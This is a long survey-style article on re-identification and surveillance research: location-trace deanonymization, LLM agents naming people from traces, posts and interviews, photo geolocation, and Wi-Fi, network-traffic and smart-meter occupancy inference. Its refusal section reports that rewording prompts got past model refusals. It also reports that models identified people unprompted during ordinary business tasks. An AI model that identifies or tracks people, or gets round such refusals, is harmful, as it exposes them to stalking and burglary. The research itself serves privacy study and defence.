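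Krumm's attacker also could not tell the nine correct names from the wrong ones, which would make the list less useful to a criminal. Krumm pointed out that software could estimate how likely each match was to be correct and keep only the most likely ones, and he expected both directories and address software to improve.

The experiment is a poor guide to the danger facing a chosen target. Krumm deliberately limited his attacker to computation because he assumed they wanted to process many people at once. Somebody interested in one trace could visit the street, or use the methods that journalists at netzpolitik.org and its partners used to work out the home addresses of five people connected to the EU.

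### A hundred thousand traces from an unnamed city

The Japanese dataset, YJMob100K, shows how much an attacker can recover even when the publisher has hidden more than names. Its publishers gave each of the 100,000 people a number and replaced real coordinates with squares on a 200-by-200 grid, without revealing where the grid was. They also replaced dates with day numbers and times with half-hour slots.

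*Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, a 2024 paper by Gergő Pintér, had already pointed to the city. Mishra and colleagues recovered it as follows:

1. They counted the location points in each square, which produced a density map of the hidden city.
2. They made eight versions of the map by flipping and turning it, in case the publishers had changed its orientation.
3. They compared each version with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, after grouping the squares into 25 large blocks to smooth out noise.
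4. They chose the city and orientation that matched best. This was Nagoya, with a correlation close to 1 (a perfect match), after undoing a flip and a quarter turn.
5. They shifted the grid in small steps over the real map until the match stopped improving.

The researchers inferred the dates from the pattern of working days and public holidays, then checked the place and dates together using events at Port Messe Nagoya, a large exhibition centre. If both were right, the square containing the centre should have been crowded during big events. It was crowded on the dates of all six events they found, and the highest peak matched the Nagoya Motor Show, which drew about 205,900 visitors.

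Mishra and colleagues describe the recovered positions as accurate to the metre, but that can apply only to the placement of the grid. Each record still locates a person in a square about 500 metres across, which in a city can contain hundreds of homes. The recovered data therefore show which neighbourhood a person was in during a particular half-hour, but not the exact address.

The researchers then found that one known place and time singled out about 13% of the people in the file, and two singled out about 97%. An attacker who knew the time only roughly would do somewhat worse, but in a separate test with wider time windows, two sightings still singled out a person at least three times in four. About 2,000 people had been in a square that nobody else in the file visited.

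They also looked at squares containing sensitive places such as hospitals, places of worship and addiction services. A person's most visited sensitive square was almost never enough to single them out, but the top three were enough for more than half of the people who had been to such squares. But a 500-metre square that contains a clinic also contains neighbouring buildings, so these figures don't show that anybody was a patient.

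For ethical reasons, Mishra and colleagues did not try to name anyone in the dataset. They reported their findings to its publishers and to data protection authorities, including Japan's. They showed that the disguise failed and that most people in the file are easy to tell apart, but no one has tested how many of them an attacker could name.

### Matching by machine learning

All the methods so far rely on counting and comparing. Machine learning is most useful when there are no exact points to compare. For example, an attacker may have a named trace from one month and want to find the same person in an unnamed file from another month.

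Trajectory-user linking is the task of assigning unnamed location traces to the people who produced them. Many models for this task convert each place into an embedding, a list of numbers, much as language models do with words. Places that people visit in similar contexts get similar lists. A neural network then processes the sequence of places in a trace and identifies the known user whose habits it most resembles. If Ruth tends to go from a surgery to a pool, for instance, the model could learn that pattern and use it to link a new trace to her, even if no time in the new trace matches one in the old.

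Gao and colleagues introduced trajectory-user linking in 2017, using social app check-ins split into six-hour segments. Researchers are still developing it, as *Multi-Relational Knowledge Graph Enhanced Embedding for Trajectory-User Linking* (2026) shows. A model for this task needs labelled examples from the people it is supposed to recognise, so it can tell an attacker more about someone they already know of but can't name a stranger.

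A related problem arises when a publisher removes even the random codes, leaving thousands of separate trips with nothing to connect them. Some cycling projects share data in this form. Ströbl and Kapp (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, tried to reassemble each person's trips using three hand-written rules:

- If one trip ends where another soon begins, and no other trip could fit, the same person probably made both.
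- A place where trips start between 6 and 10 a.m. or end between 6 p.m. and midnight is probably a home, and trips to and from it belong together.
- Two groups of trips that share a place few others visit probably belong to the same person. This could connect trips from someone's own flat with trips from their partner's.

They tested the rules on 1,186 trips by 74 people in Berlin and 5,101 trips by 73 people in Beijing. The home rule helped the most. The simulated attacker then used four random points from a target's trips to find the groups containing those points. For the most exposed quarter of people in Berlin, precision was 96% and recall 86%, so the attacker typically got 19 trips, 18 of which were among the target's 21. In Beijing, precision was 77% and recall 66%. The typical person was less exposed. The median score combining precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 in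 Berlin and 0.28 in Beijing.

Making more trips didn't increase people's risk, but in Beijing, going to places that few others visited did. A privacy-conscious user of a cycling app might cut 100 to 300 metres off each end of every trip. Doing this reduced the median score by 0.15 in Berlin but didn't reduce it in Beijing.

The rules outperformed a deep-learning system on almost every measure, even though the researchers gave that system the number of people in the data. The system was a weak baseline because its designers built it to group similar trips, and strangers with the same commute make similar trips. The small number of participants may also have improved the rules' results, because the rules discard any square where trips by different people could be confused. A file with half the cyclists in Berlin would contain many more such squares. On the other hand, many participants went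 to the same universities or worked for the same company, which made them harder to separate than a random group of residents.

Machine learning can also sharpen location traces that a publisher has blurred. *Learning to Attack* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) considers a publisher that repeatedly releases a person's position, each time as a region large enough that a guess at the exact grid square would probably be wrong. Each release may be safe by itself, but the sequence rules out many possibilities because people can't jump between distant squares and tend to follow common routes.

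Their attacker uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that estimates a sequence of unseen states (the true squares) from a sequence of clues (the published regions). The model never sees a true location during training. It guesses a path, works out which regions the publisher would have released for that path, and compares them with the regions actually published. It then strengthens the assumptions behind the guess if the overlap is close, or weakens them if it is poor. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which software improves by pursuing a reward. The model also alternates between reading the sequence forwards and backwards, because where someone goes next can help show where they are now.

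Across four datasets, the trained attacker's average error was between 22% and 31% lower than that of random guessing inside each region, a modest gain over a very weak baseline. The largest error in each trace barely changed in three of the four datasets, and a version without one part of the reward system did worse than random guessing in three of the four. Because the attack recovers places rather than names, an attacker would mainly use it to prepare for a match by home and work locations.

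### Whether unique means identified

The main objection to all this work is that a trace can be the only match in a dataset without its owner being identified. Farzanehfar and colleagues point out that even their 22% floor is far above the 5% re-identification risk that a United Nations data centre accepts. That comparison treats every unique trace as identified, which critics dispute.

One reason to doubt a match is that most datasets cover only part of a population. Suppose an attacker knows a few things about Ruth that fit five people in her town, including her, and has a file containing traces from a random tenth of the residents. If exactly one trace in the file fits, the chance that it is Ruth's is only one in five, so the match is probably wrong even though it is unique in the file. If the attacker knows that Ruth is in the file, perhaps because they have seen the weather app on her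 phone, a single match must be hers, provided the file recorded her at the times in question.

That proviso is a second problem. A unicity test draws its known points from the trace, so the trace always contains them, whereas a real sighting may fall in a gap. If somebody saw Ruth at the bakery at 12:50 but her phone sent nothing between noon and 1:30, a strict search would reject her own trace. Pyrgelis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this. They also cite a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues, which compared traces of 2.1 million Chinese mobile users with records from a social network and a review site. The study found that existing matching methods underestimated how often records of the same person disagree about place and time. High unicity in one dataset therefore doesn't guarantee high recall when an attacker brings information from another.

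The outside information needed to match a trace to a person is common, and people have already used it. Posts with place tags, online reviews, holiday photographs and receipts all put a named person somewhere at a known time. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how paparazzi photographs showing taxis' identification numbers made it possible to find celebrities' trips in New York's published taxi records. Ströbl and Kapp cite another case, in which Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague used a little public information to identify several people in supposedly anonymous travel-card data and recover years of their journeys.

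Each side is right about a different kind of attacker. Unicity probably overstates what a stranger could do with four chance sightings and a patchy file from a data broker. It is much less informative about a colleague or former partner, for whom gaps in the data matter little, because they know the target's home and workplace and don't need a sighting to match a time recorded in the data.

Naming everyone in a file is still harder than naming one person, because each trace needs a separate lookup. Krumm's software used a single phone directory and took the nearest entry. A human investigator would also check staff pages, property records and social media, but this is too slow to do for a million traces unless language-model agents can do the searching.

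## Language-model agents that put names to traces and posts

In *WhereUAt*, staff at CNIL, the French data protection authority, tried to put names to location traces by hand. They picked 20 identifiers at random, looked up homes and workplaces, mainly in phone directories and on LinkedIn respectively, and quickly found several names, though with varying precision.

A language-model agent can now do the same work over many steps without human help. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes how the agent plans a search, chooses a tool, reads the results, revises its reasoning, and repeats until it has an answer or meets a stopping condition. A trained analyst already knows how to do all of this. Unlike older software, an agent can weigh loose evidence, for example to judge whether the hygienist on a surgery's staff page is probably the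 woman in the phone directory.

### From coordinates to a name

Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested whether agents could get from raw coordinates to a name by themselves. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who consented to the use of their home and work addresses. They simulated three weeks of location points around each person's true addresses instead of collecting real movements, and added invented leisure stops, gaps and imprecise readings modelled on a real data broker's file. The agents could read anything freely available on the web but couldn't use fake profiles or other deception.

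The software worked in three broad phases:

1. It found the home and work anchors from the hours at which points clustered.
2. It converted the anchors into addresses and looked up the home in Switzerland's national register of buildings. A single-family house allowed a full identification. A small block of flats limited the result to a household unless later evidence was unusually strong, and a large block or a non-residential building could end the search.
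3. It looked in directories and registers for people who fitted both the home and the workplace, ranked them, and sought independent confirmation of the top candidate. Without positive evidence for a candidate, it gave no name.

Later phases could add to earlier conclusions but couldn't change them. This rule stopped the software from adjusting an address to fit a promising name, but it also prevented later phases from correcting a wrong house number.

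The researchers checked by hand, through web searches, how far each participant could be identified at all, and then compared the software's answers.

| What the researchers judged possible | Software named one person | Software found only a household | Software gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full identification (25 people) | 18, all correct | 2 | 5 |
| Household only (2 people) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
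| No identification (16 people) | 1, wrong | 1, wrong | 14 |

The software named 19 people and got 18 right, a precision of 95%. Its recall was 18 out of 25, or 72%. Because it named only 19 people, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 99%. It got one name wrong because it matched a person to the wrong address.

In two of the misses, the software found the right household, and so the right surname. In two others, it found the right person but rejected the name because it couldn't confirm the workplace or because the home seemed to be in a building with several dwellings. A less cautious attacker could loosen these rules and would probably get more correct names, but also more wrong ones.

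Building type mattered mainly because it limited what the software was allowed to conclude. About half of the participants lived in single-household buildings, but Thees and colleagues don't report how many of the 18 did. People with a larger online presence were easier to name, especially the 19 whose details appeared in a public residential register. Ruth, the dental hygienist, would be close to an ideal target because she lives alone in a house and her employer publishes staff photographs. If she moved to a flat in a large block, the software might stop before it looked for a name.

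Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with the 5% of drivers whom Krumm named in 2007. Their fairer figure for this comparison is 42% (18 out of 43), because Krumm's 5% is a share of all drivers, including those nobody could have found in his directory. Krumm also used real GPS tracks, while their traces were simulated. Real broker data may be noisier, which would make it harder to find the right house, but real leisure stops could also give an agent more clues, such as a sports club that publishes its members' names.

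The sample was small and came from one country with an unusually useful building register. About three quarters of the participants had a LinkedIn profile, so they may have been easier to find than most people. The researchers ran each case only once, so they can't say how often a second run would give a different answer. The study is good evidence that agents can do this work for a few dollars and in a few minutes per person. It doesn't show that they do it more accurately than people, because the researchers didn't give the same traces to a human analyst.

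### From posts to a name

People can also be identified from what they write. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could name the people behind online accounts. To check the answers without exposing anyone, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and usernames, had a language model summarise each person's posts, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly (67% recall) and 25 wrongly (90% precision). On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52%.

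A second experiment used a fixed pool of accounts instead of the open web, which let the researchers measure recall at a chosen level of precision. They tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A language model extracted biographical details from the posts, and embeddings narrowed the pool to the 100 most similar accounts. One model then chose the best candidate, and a stronger one checked the match and gave it a confidence score.

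| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings alone | 26% | 4% |
| Embeddings, then reasoning by language models | 54% | 45% |

The older method adapts a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named people by giving extra weight to rarely rated films. It was a weak baseline here because each person's career had to be reduced to 332 yes-or-no attributes. Lermen and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which both methods used the same film ratings extracted from Reddit posts. At 99% precision, the older method identified nobody and the new one identified 2.8% of users. Recall depended heavily on how much people had written. At 90% precision, it was 3% for users whose two sets of posts had one film in common and 48% for those with ten or more.

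Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reused the Netflix data. Given two slightly wrong ratings and 1,000 possible people, GPT-5 found the right person 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, every method scored above 97%. So when the data are already in a table, agents improve little on the older methods unless there are very few clues. They help much more with ordinary prose, which the older methods couldn't use until someone turned it into a table.

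Ko and colleagues also gave a web-searching agent 40 search histories from a set that AOL released in 2006. They chose histories with recurring places, jobs or interests, and excluded any in which people had searched for their own names. The agent identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. In one case it combined a specialised profession, local institutions and a few venues, none of which alone would have identified the person. The agent found only one name from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations.

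### Real interviews and newer models

Most of these tests used accounts whose owners hadn't tried very hard to hide. A better test of anonymity is a set of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, which Anthropic published with identifying details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) first showed that agents could identify some of the 125 scientists in the set, recovering six identities from 24 interviews. Lermen and colleagues used an agent to try to identify 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct after checking by hand. The often-quoted figure of 9 out of 125 therefore includes 92 scientists the agent never tried to identify. The figure also depends on the researchers' judgement, since nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the true names.

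The identification rate across all 1,250 interviews is much lower. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) found 53 interviews that agents could trace to a specific person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, and found 43, or 3.4%. Scientists were easier to identify than other workers, probably because their papers describe the same projects as their interviews.

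Wen and Li then built a test with known answers, using 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. A language model wrote an imaginary interview with each person, based on facts from their web pages. Of 15 model set-ups, the best five correctly named 47% to 48% of the people. For six of the set-ups, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct, so an attacker could use the confidence ratings to discard most of the wrong guesses.

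Most failures happened during the search. When the right name appeared in an agent's search results, the agent gave it 91% of the time, but even the best set-up found the name for only 53% of the interviews. Without web search, three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still named 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

These people had all chosen to be public, so the rates are weak evidence about everybody else. Even within the group, counting only high-confidence answers, the set-ups identified professors 51% of the time on average and actors 6%. A research topic may belong to a single professor, whereas a whole cast shares a film credit. Most jobs, including Ruth's, leave less of a public record than a professor's.

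### Knowing who without knowing when

Posts tend to show what someone does for a living, where they studied and what they care about, and much of this stays true for years. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into two halves a year apart and could still match a third of the users at 99% precision. Location traces show where someone lives and works. Both can change in a week, but until they do, the traces also show when the person is at each.

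Identifying the person behind a forum account tells a burglar when that person's house is empty only if the posts mention it. Suppose Ruth uses a pseudonym on a swimming forum, where she once complained about the crowd on Tuesday evenings. Anyone who links the account to her learns about a habit, but not that she leaves home at about half past six. The post would be more useful to someone who already had an unnamed location trace with a cluster of points at the pool, because it would help confirm whose trace it was.

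### Location from ordinary photographs

A photograph can reveal where it was taken even without a location tag. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 iPhone photographs, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes, in six parts of California. They asked 13 models and 268 people with no special expertise where the photographs were taken. The models relied on clues such as architecture, vegetation, light, street signs, number-plate designs and bins.

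Luo and colleagues counted an answer as precise if it fell within 564 metres of the true location, a threshold taken from California's privacy law. With one guess per photograph, Gemini 2.5 Pro was precise for 20% of the photographs, GPT-5 for 17%, and the human volunteers for 6%. When GPT-5 gave an answer, its typical error was 4.4 kilometres, compared with 37 kilometres for the volunteers.

A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers about one square kilometre, roughly the area that a phone mast record gives, so many of the "precise" answers would identify a neighbourhood rather than a particular home. The models were also less accurate on the most sensitive pictures, scoring 11 percentage points lower on pictures of homes than on personal photographs taken elsewhere, and nearly three points lower again when the picture showed both a home and an identifiable person.

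Newer models can locate photographs without special preparation. In *Where or Who?* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested two of them on 4,536 photographs from Flickr. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24% within a kilometre of where they were taken, and GPT-6.1 Sol 17%. These scores aren't comparable with those from California, because the photographs and the distance threshold differ.

Jiang and colleagues focused mainly on specialised tools that locate a picture by comparing it with a large stored collection. They found that many of these tools work partly by recognising the photographer. The leading tool, GeoRanker, had an accuracy of 25% when the researchers removed random pictures from the collection, but only 12% when they removed the same number of pictures by the same photographers. This makes the usual rankings misleading, but it might also help an attacker, because if someone posts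 one picture with a place tag and another without, the first could help to locate the second.

A single photograph gives one place and, at best, one time, so inferring a routine takes a series, such as weekly pictures from the same gym. Thees and colleagues expect future attackers to add photo geolocation and face recognition to agents like theirs, though they tested neither.

### How often models refuse

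AI companies train their models to refuse some harmful requests, and a model that reliably refused to identify people would be an obstacle to attackers. So far, refusals have been uncommon in published tests. Ko and colleagues made 60 pairs of small tables, each pair consisting of one table with identities and one without, with exactly one person appearing in both. They explicitly asked models to find that person. Claude 4.5 refused no more than 10% of the time in any version of the test, and o4-mini no more than 20%.

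GPT-5 refused most often when the clues were places and times and the user named a target, which was the closest of all the requests tested to what a stalker would ask. It refused in 5 of 20 cases and complied in the other 15. Its success rate was 65%, compared with 90% when the user named nobody and asked for any match. Ko and colleagues suspect that a named person combined with locations looks like tracking, which safety training may cover more heavily.

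Models also identified people when nobody had asked them to. Given the same tables and an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 worked out who the shared person was in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in 25% or fewer. Training a model to recognise suspicious requests can't prevent this, because the request isn't suspicious.

A company that runs a model can add a standing instruction to protect privacy. In Ko and colleagues' test, this cut the rate of successful matches of named targets to 2% for GPT-5 and 3% for Claude 4.5, but Claude's completion rate on legitimate tasks fell from 99% to 45%. Wen and Li tried a similar instruction on 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the interviewee. The average success rate fell from 75% to 22%, with wide variation. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, stopped naming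 anyone, while Llama 4 Maverick's success rate rose slightly.

When Wen and Li's models withheld a name, their searches had already found it in 37% of cases, and the answer still described the person in detail in 58%, sometimes well enough for a reader to identify them. Someone who sets up their own agent to find people also has no reason to give it a privacy instruction.

Models vary widely in their willingness to say where a photograph was taken. In Luo and colleagues' test, GPT-4o gave a usable address for 13% of the pictures, Claude Sonnet 4 for 23% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 85%. Not every missing answer was a refusal, since vague replies also counted as missing. When the researchers changed how they asked, four models gave answers for between 74% and 100% of the pictures they had previously skipped, but a precise location for only 3% to 12% of them. Models are also poor at judging how much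 to reveal. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models about where photographs were taken. The amount of detail in the answers matched what human annotators thought appropriate less than half the time, with some answers giving too much and others too little.

An attacker can also avoid making a request that looks harmful. Lermen and colleagues' method consists mostly of summarising, comparing and ranking text. This resembles normal use, and they doubt that companies could reliably detect it. Lermen's plain-language account of the same research, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, adds that agents sometimes refused to help but that small changes to the prompt got round this. With open-weight models, users can remove the safeguards altogether, and no company monitors what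 they ask. Two such models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five most accurate in Wen and Li's test.

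## Reading household activity from Wi-Fi, network traffic and electricity use

Someone who knows a target's name and address may still not know when the home is empty. Without a location trace, they can try occupancy inference, judging from indirect signals whether anyone is in a building. These signals are side channels, by-products of a device's normal operation that leak information. Sound is one side channel, and researchers have also read household activity from encrypted network traffic, the way bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals, and electricity use.

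### Encrypted network traffic

Encryption hides the content of a message but not the fact that a device has sent one. Wi-Fi messages reach every receiver in range, so each carries the unencrypted address of the device it is meant for. A listener can log these addresses, along with the time, length and signal strength of each message. Part of the address often identifies the device's manufacturer, though some phones and laptops use random addresses. Bluetooth devices may also broadcast their model names.

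An internet provider sees the traffic going in and out of a home, but not the separate addresses of the devices inside. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* cites work by Apthorpe and colleagues showing that a provider can still infer what kinds of devices a home contains from the servers they contact and how much data they send.

Most published attacks on this traffic use machine learning. Researchers might switch a smart plug on and off many times, record the burst of messages each time, and train a model on their lengths and order. The model can then look for the same burst in another home with the same plug. Additional software looks for sequences of events, such as the order in which door sensors fire when someone comes home. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) lists laboratory tests of such methods on 19 and 23 devices. It also describes TrafficSpy, which looks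 for habits in traffic sent through a VPN, a service that bundles a home's traffic into one encrypted stream.

These methods take expertise, labelled examples and often copies of the target's devices. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* examined how much a neighbour could learn without any of them. A 2025 thesis and a 2026 paper share this title, but they should count as one experiment in one five-room flat because their devices and guest visit match. The analysis followed one resident's devices. For three weeks, three Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers) in the living room recorded traffic from the rest of the flat. The researchers then plotted each device's traffic and chose thresholds to separate "off", "idle" and "active", without using machine learning.

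They inferred sleep from the hours when the phone went quiet, work from steady laptop traffic while the phone stayed in one area, and absence when both devices went quiet together. Differences in signal strength at the three receivers gave a rough direction for each device. It was about right for four of the six stationary devices, which was enough to guess where the office and bedroom were. An earlier three-week recording with a single receiver showed a weekly schedule that fitted university attendance, with weekday traffic that usually began at almost exactly six in the morning and stopped between about nine and half past four. In the later recording, two unfamiliar phones joined the network one evening and disappeared shortly before noon the next day, which revealed that the resident had overnight guests.

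Neither version reports how often its inferences about sleep, work and absence were right, and some are doubtful. When one guest's phone sent a burst of data at four in the morning, the 2026 paper interprets this as the guest waking up, whereas the 2025 thesis attributes that phone's overnight traffic to background processes. One afternoon, the phone and laptop both stopped sending data at about a quarter past three. Anyone monitoring only those two devices might have concluded that the resident had gone out, but the television had just started streaming. The simple thresholds also couldn't show whether the smart bulbs were on or off.

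A test in one home can show that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed. The conditions also made the attack easier, because the receivers were behind an internal wall of the same flat and the researchers had fixed the router to a single radio channel. They also recorded the smart devices being installed, when several revealed their exact models and the phone apps sent the household's Wi-Fi password unencrypted. A neighbour would have to be listening when the devices were installed to capture this information.

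The basic weakness probably generalises, because readable addresses are part of how Wi-Fi works and most people use their phones every day. Inferring that nobody is home should be easiest when the target lives alone, like Ruth, the hypothetical dental hygienist. In a family home, every resident's phone has to stop transmitting before the house looks empty, and a child or grandparent may not have a phone.

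### How a body disturbs a Wi-Fi signal

Network traffic comes from devices, so it can't be used to detect a person who isn't using one. Wi-Fi sensing can detect such a person because the human body, which is mostly water, reflects and absorbs radio waves.

A Wi-Fi signal reaches its receiver by many paths at once, some direct and some after bouncing off walls, furniture and people. The receiver gets the sum of them all:

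H(f) = Σ aₗ · e^(−2πi·f·τₗ)

Here f is the frequency, aₗ is the strength of path l, and τₗ is the signal's travel time along it. Each term behaves like a clock hand of length aₗ that makes one full turn for every wavelength added to the path. A person walking across the room blocks some paths and lengthens or shortens others, so the hands turn and the sum fluctuates.

Even a person sitting still leaves a faint, regular rhythm in a Wi-Fi signal by breathing. At 5 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, the wavelength is about 6 centimetres. If someone's chest moves by 5 millimetres, the path of the signal reflecting off it can change in length by up to a centimetre, which shifts the reflected wave by up to a sixth of a cycle.

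Wi-Fi devices constantly measure H to correct for these distortions. These measurements are called channel state information. *Path to Diversity* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that devices normally hide them from other software, and that reading them requires particular older hardware or modified firmware. This used to be a serious obstacle for an eavesdropper.

Beamforming feedback removes much of that obstacle. Newer routers use several antennas to aim their signal at each device, and to do that they need to know what the path to the device looks like. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security*, set out the exchange:

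1. The router announces a measurement and sends a known test signal.
2. The device compares the signal it received with the one it expected, which gives H for every pair of antennas at many frequencies.
3. The device splits H into three matrices, H = USV†, and keeps the first columns of V, which describe the directions in which the router should aim.
4. It compresses those columns into a list of angles and sends them back to the router without encryption.

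Those angles summarize how the room and everybody in it shape the signal. Any ordinary Wi-Fi card that can listen to other devices' traffic can record them without the network's password. The device takes the measurement inside the home and sends it as digital data. Walls and distance therefore don't blur it, and a listener outside receives either the same numbers as the router or nothing.

### Detecting that someone is home

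*Lend Me Your Beam* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes LeakyBeam, a system that uses this feedback to detect whether anyone is home. It checks for large fluctuations, which suggest movement, and then for the rhythm of breathing. It needs no examples from the target's home. The researchers tested it with eight volunteers, eight router models and nine layouts across three buildings, and collected about 49 hours of data using a laptop outside.

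In 30-second samples, LeakyBeam detected people 82.7% of the time when someone was home and correctly identified an empty home 96.7% of the time. Without the breathing step, it detected people only 57.9% of the time because it missed most of those who were sitting or standing still.

A separate test measured accuracy at different distances, using the average of the two rates, for which random guessing scores 50%. LeakyBeam scored about 88% at 20 metres from the building, but its accuracy fell sharply at 25 metres, where the laptop stopped receiving the messages. An older method based on channel state information scored 68% right outside the wall, but at five metres it did no better than guessing.

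The important error for a burglar is a report that a home is empty when someone is inside. If someone is home for half of the burglar's checks, LeakyBeam would report "empty" about 114 times in 200 checks, and about 17 of those reports (15%) would be wrong. If there is an 80% chance that someone is home, about 42% of the "empty" reports would be wrong. Checking repeatedly would help only if the errors were independent, and often they wouldn't be. For example, someone sitting in a room far from any Wi-Fi device could go undetected all evening.

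LeakyBeam's ability to detect someone depends on their distance from a connected device inside the home. It could detect a person walking at up to seven metres, and it detected someone sitting down 87% of the time at four metres. The test covered walking, stretching, standing and sitting but not sleeping, so it gives little evidence of how well the method would work in a bedroom at night. A robot vacuum cleaner could also make an empty house look occupied.

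Xiao and colleagues also tried to track a person from room to room. Their ten-minute test took place in a large two-storey building with one device in each of five rooms. They compared the room showing the strongest signs of a person with the volunteer's actual location. They describe this as a feasibility study, and it relied on knowing where each device was.

### Recognising who it is

In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) used the feedback to recognise individuals by how they walk. They recorded 197 people walking past a router and four Wi-Fi receivers, and got usable feedback from 161. Each person walked normally 40 times, and also walked fast, through a turnstile, with a backpack and with a crate of bottles. A neural network trained on 80% of the normal walks identified the person in the remaining walks with 99.5% accuracy. With only eight training walks per person, it was right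 more than 90% of the time. It also worked on the other walking styles without extra training.

The experiment shows that the feedback contains far more information about a person's body than its designers intended. But the 99.5% figure does not measure how likely a stranger with a laptop would be to identify a passer-by.

The network needed labelled walks from every person it was meant to recognise, and it matched every recording to one of the 161 people in its training data, even if the walker was a stranger. It also links recordings only to each other, so an attacker needs another source for the person's name. Todt and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a phone's network address as the label on days when the target carries the phone, and then recognise the target on a day when the phone stays at home. Their example is a state that watches protesters through a café's Wi-Fi.

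The walks used for training and testing probably came from a single visit, since participants took part for no more than an hour. They would have worn the same shoes and clothes throughout, and the researchers had asked them to avoid baggy clothing, skirts and heels. To check whether the network was recognising the room's condition at the time rather than the person, the researchers gave it recordings of the empty room. Two guesses included the person who had walked just before or after only 2.3% of the time. This largely rules out the room as an explanation, but the network could still have been recognising people's shoes. It is still unknown whether it would recognise the same people a month later.

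The largest drop came when the researchers trained the network on one receiver and tested it on another. Accuracy fell below 5% for the receiver they mainly trained on, but passed 25% for one pair of receivers that stood in the same place at different heights. A body disturbs each signal path differently, so what the network learned from one path was of little use on another. In the café example, the useful devices would be ones that never move, such as a wall-mounted speaker, rather than customers' laptops.

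Ruth lives alone, so a burglar wouldn't need any of this. If LeakyBeam detected someone in her house, it would probably be Ruth.

### Labelled examples and new rooms

Other kinds of Wi-Fi sensing have the same difficulty with new surroundings. *Robust Cross-Domain WiFi Fall Detection via Physics-Driven Attention-Enhanced Transformers* (2026) lists room layout, device position, people and obstacles among the causes. A model trained in one flat learns how people's movements look among that flat's signal reflections.

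Accuracy can fall sharply when a model is used with devices or in places it wasn't trained on. In *CSI-Agent* (2026), one method scored 0.98 out of 1 on the devices it was trained on and 0.27 on different ones, even after it had seen one labelled example of each category from the new devices. *Rethinking RSSI for WiFi Sensing* (2026) trained models with one receiver at one location and tested them at others. The best was right 77% of the time, while a model that used only signal strength was right 51%. According to *Wi-CBR* (2025), most models perform close to random guessing without examples from the new environment.

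Training on more varied data helps somewhat. *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters* (2025) combined 14 datasets and found that large-scale general training improved accuracy in unfamiliar settings by 2.2% to 15.7% over ordinary training.

An attacker outside a stranger's home can't easily collect labelled examples, because labelling them requires knowing who was inside and what they were doing. A former partner could have collected them while living there. LeakyBeam largely avoids the problem by detecting only whether anyone is home. Movement and breathing disturb the signal in any room, so it doesn't have to learn how a particular person affects the signal in a particular place.

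In 2025, the IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standards, published an amendment to support Wi-Fi sensing, according to Luke James of Tom's Hardware. The *BFId* team argues that the amendment lacks adequate privacy protections.

### Electricity use

A smart meter records a home's total electricity use at regular intervals. Non-intrusive load monitoring estimates how much of that total each appliance uses, without a sensor on each one. It works because appliances change the total in characteristic ways. A kettle might add 3,000 watts for three minutes, while a fridge adds perhaps 100 watts and switches on and off day and night. A model learns these patterns from homes where researchers have metered each appliance separately, then looks for the combination of appliances that best explains the total in a new home.

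Software can infer whether someone is home from which appliances are running. A fridge runs whether or not anyone is in, but a kettle normally needs someone to switch it on. Software can also do this without identifying appliances, by comparing the home's total electricity use with its usual minimum, which is typically the level when everyone is out or asleep.

How much the readings reveal depends heavily on the interval between them. Suppose a home uses a steady 150 watts and someone boils a kettle once.

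| Interval between readings | What the kettle does to the record | What an observer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Use jumps to 3,150 watts for 180 readings | Someone probably boiled a kettle, at a known second |
| 1 minute | About three readings rise to 3,150 watts | Someone probably boiled a kettle, at a known minute |
| 30 minutes | One reading rises to an average of 450 watts | Something used extra power in that half-hour |
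| 1 day | The average rises from 150 to 156 watts | Nothing |

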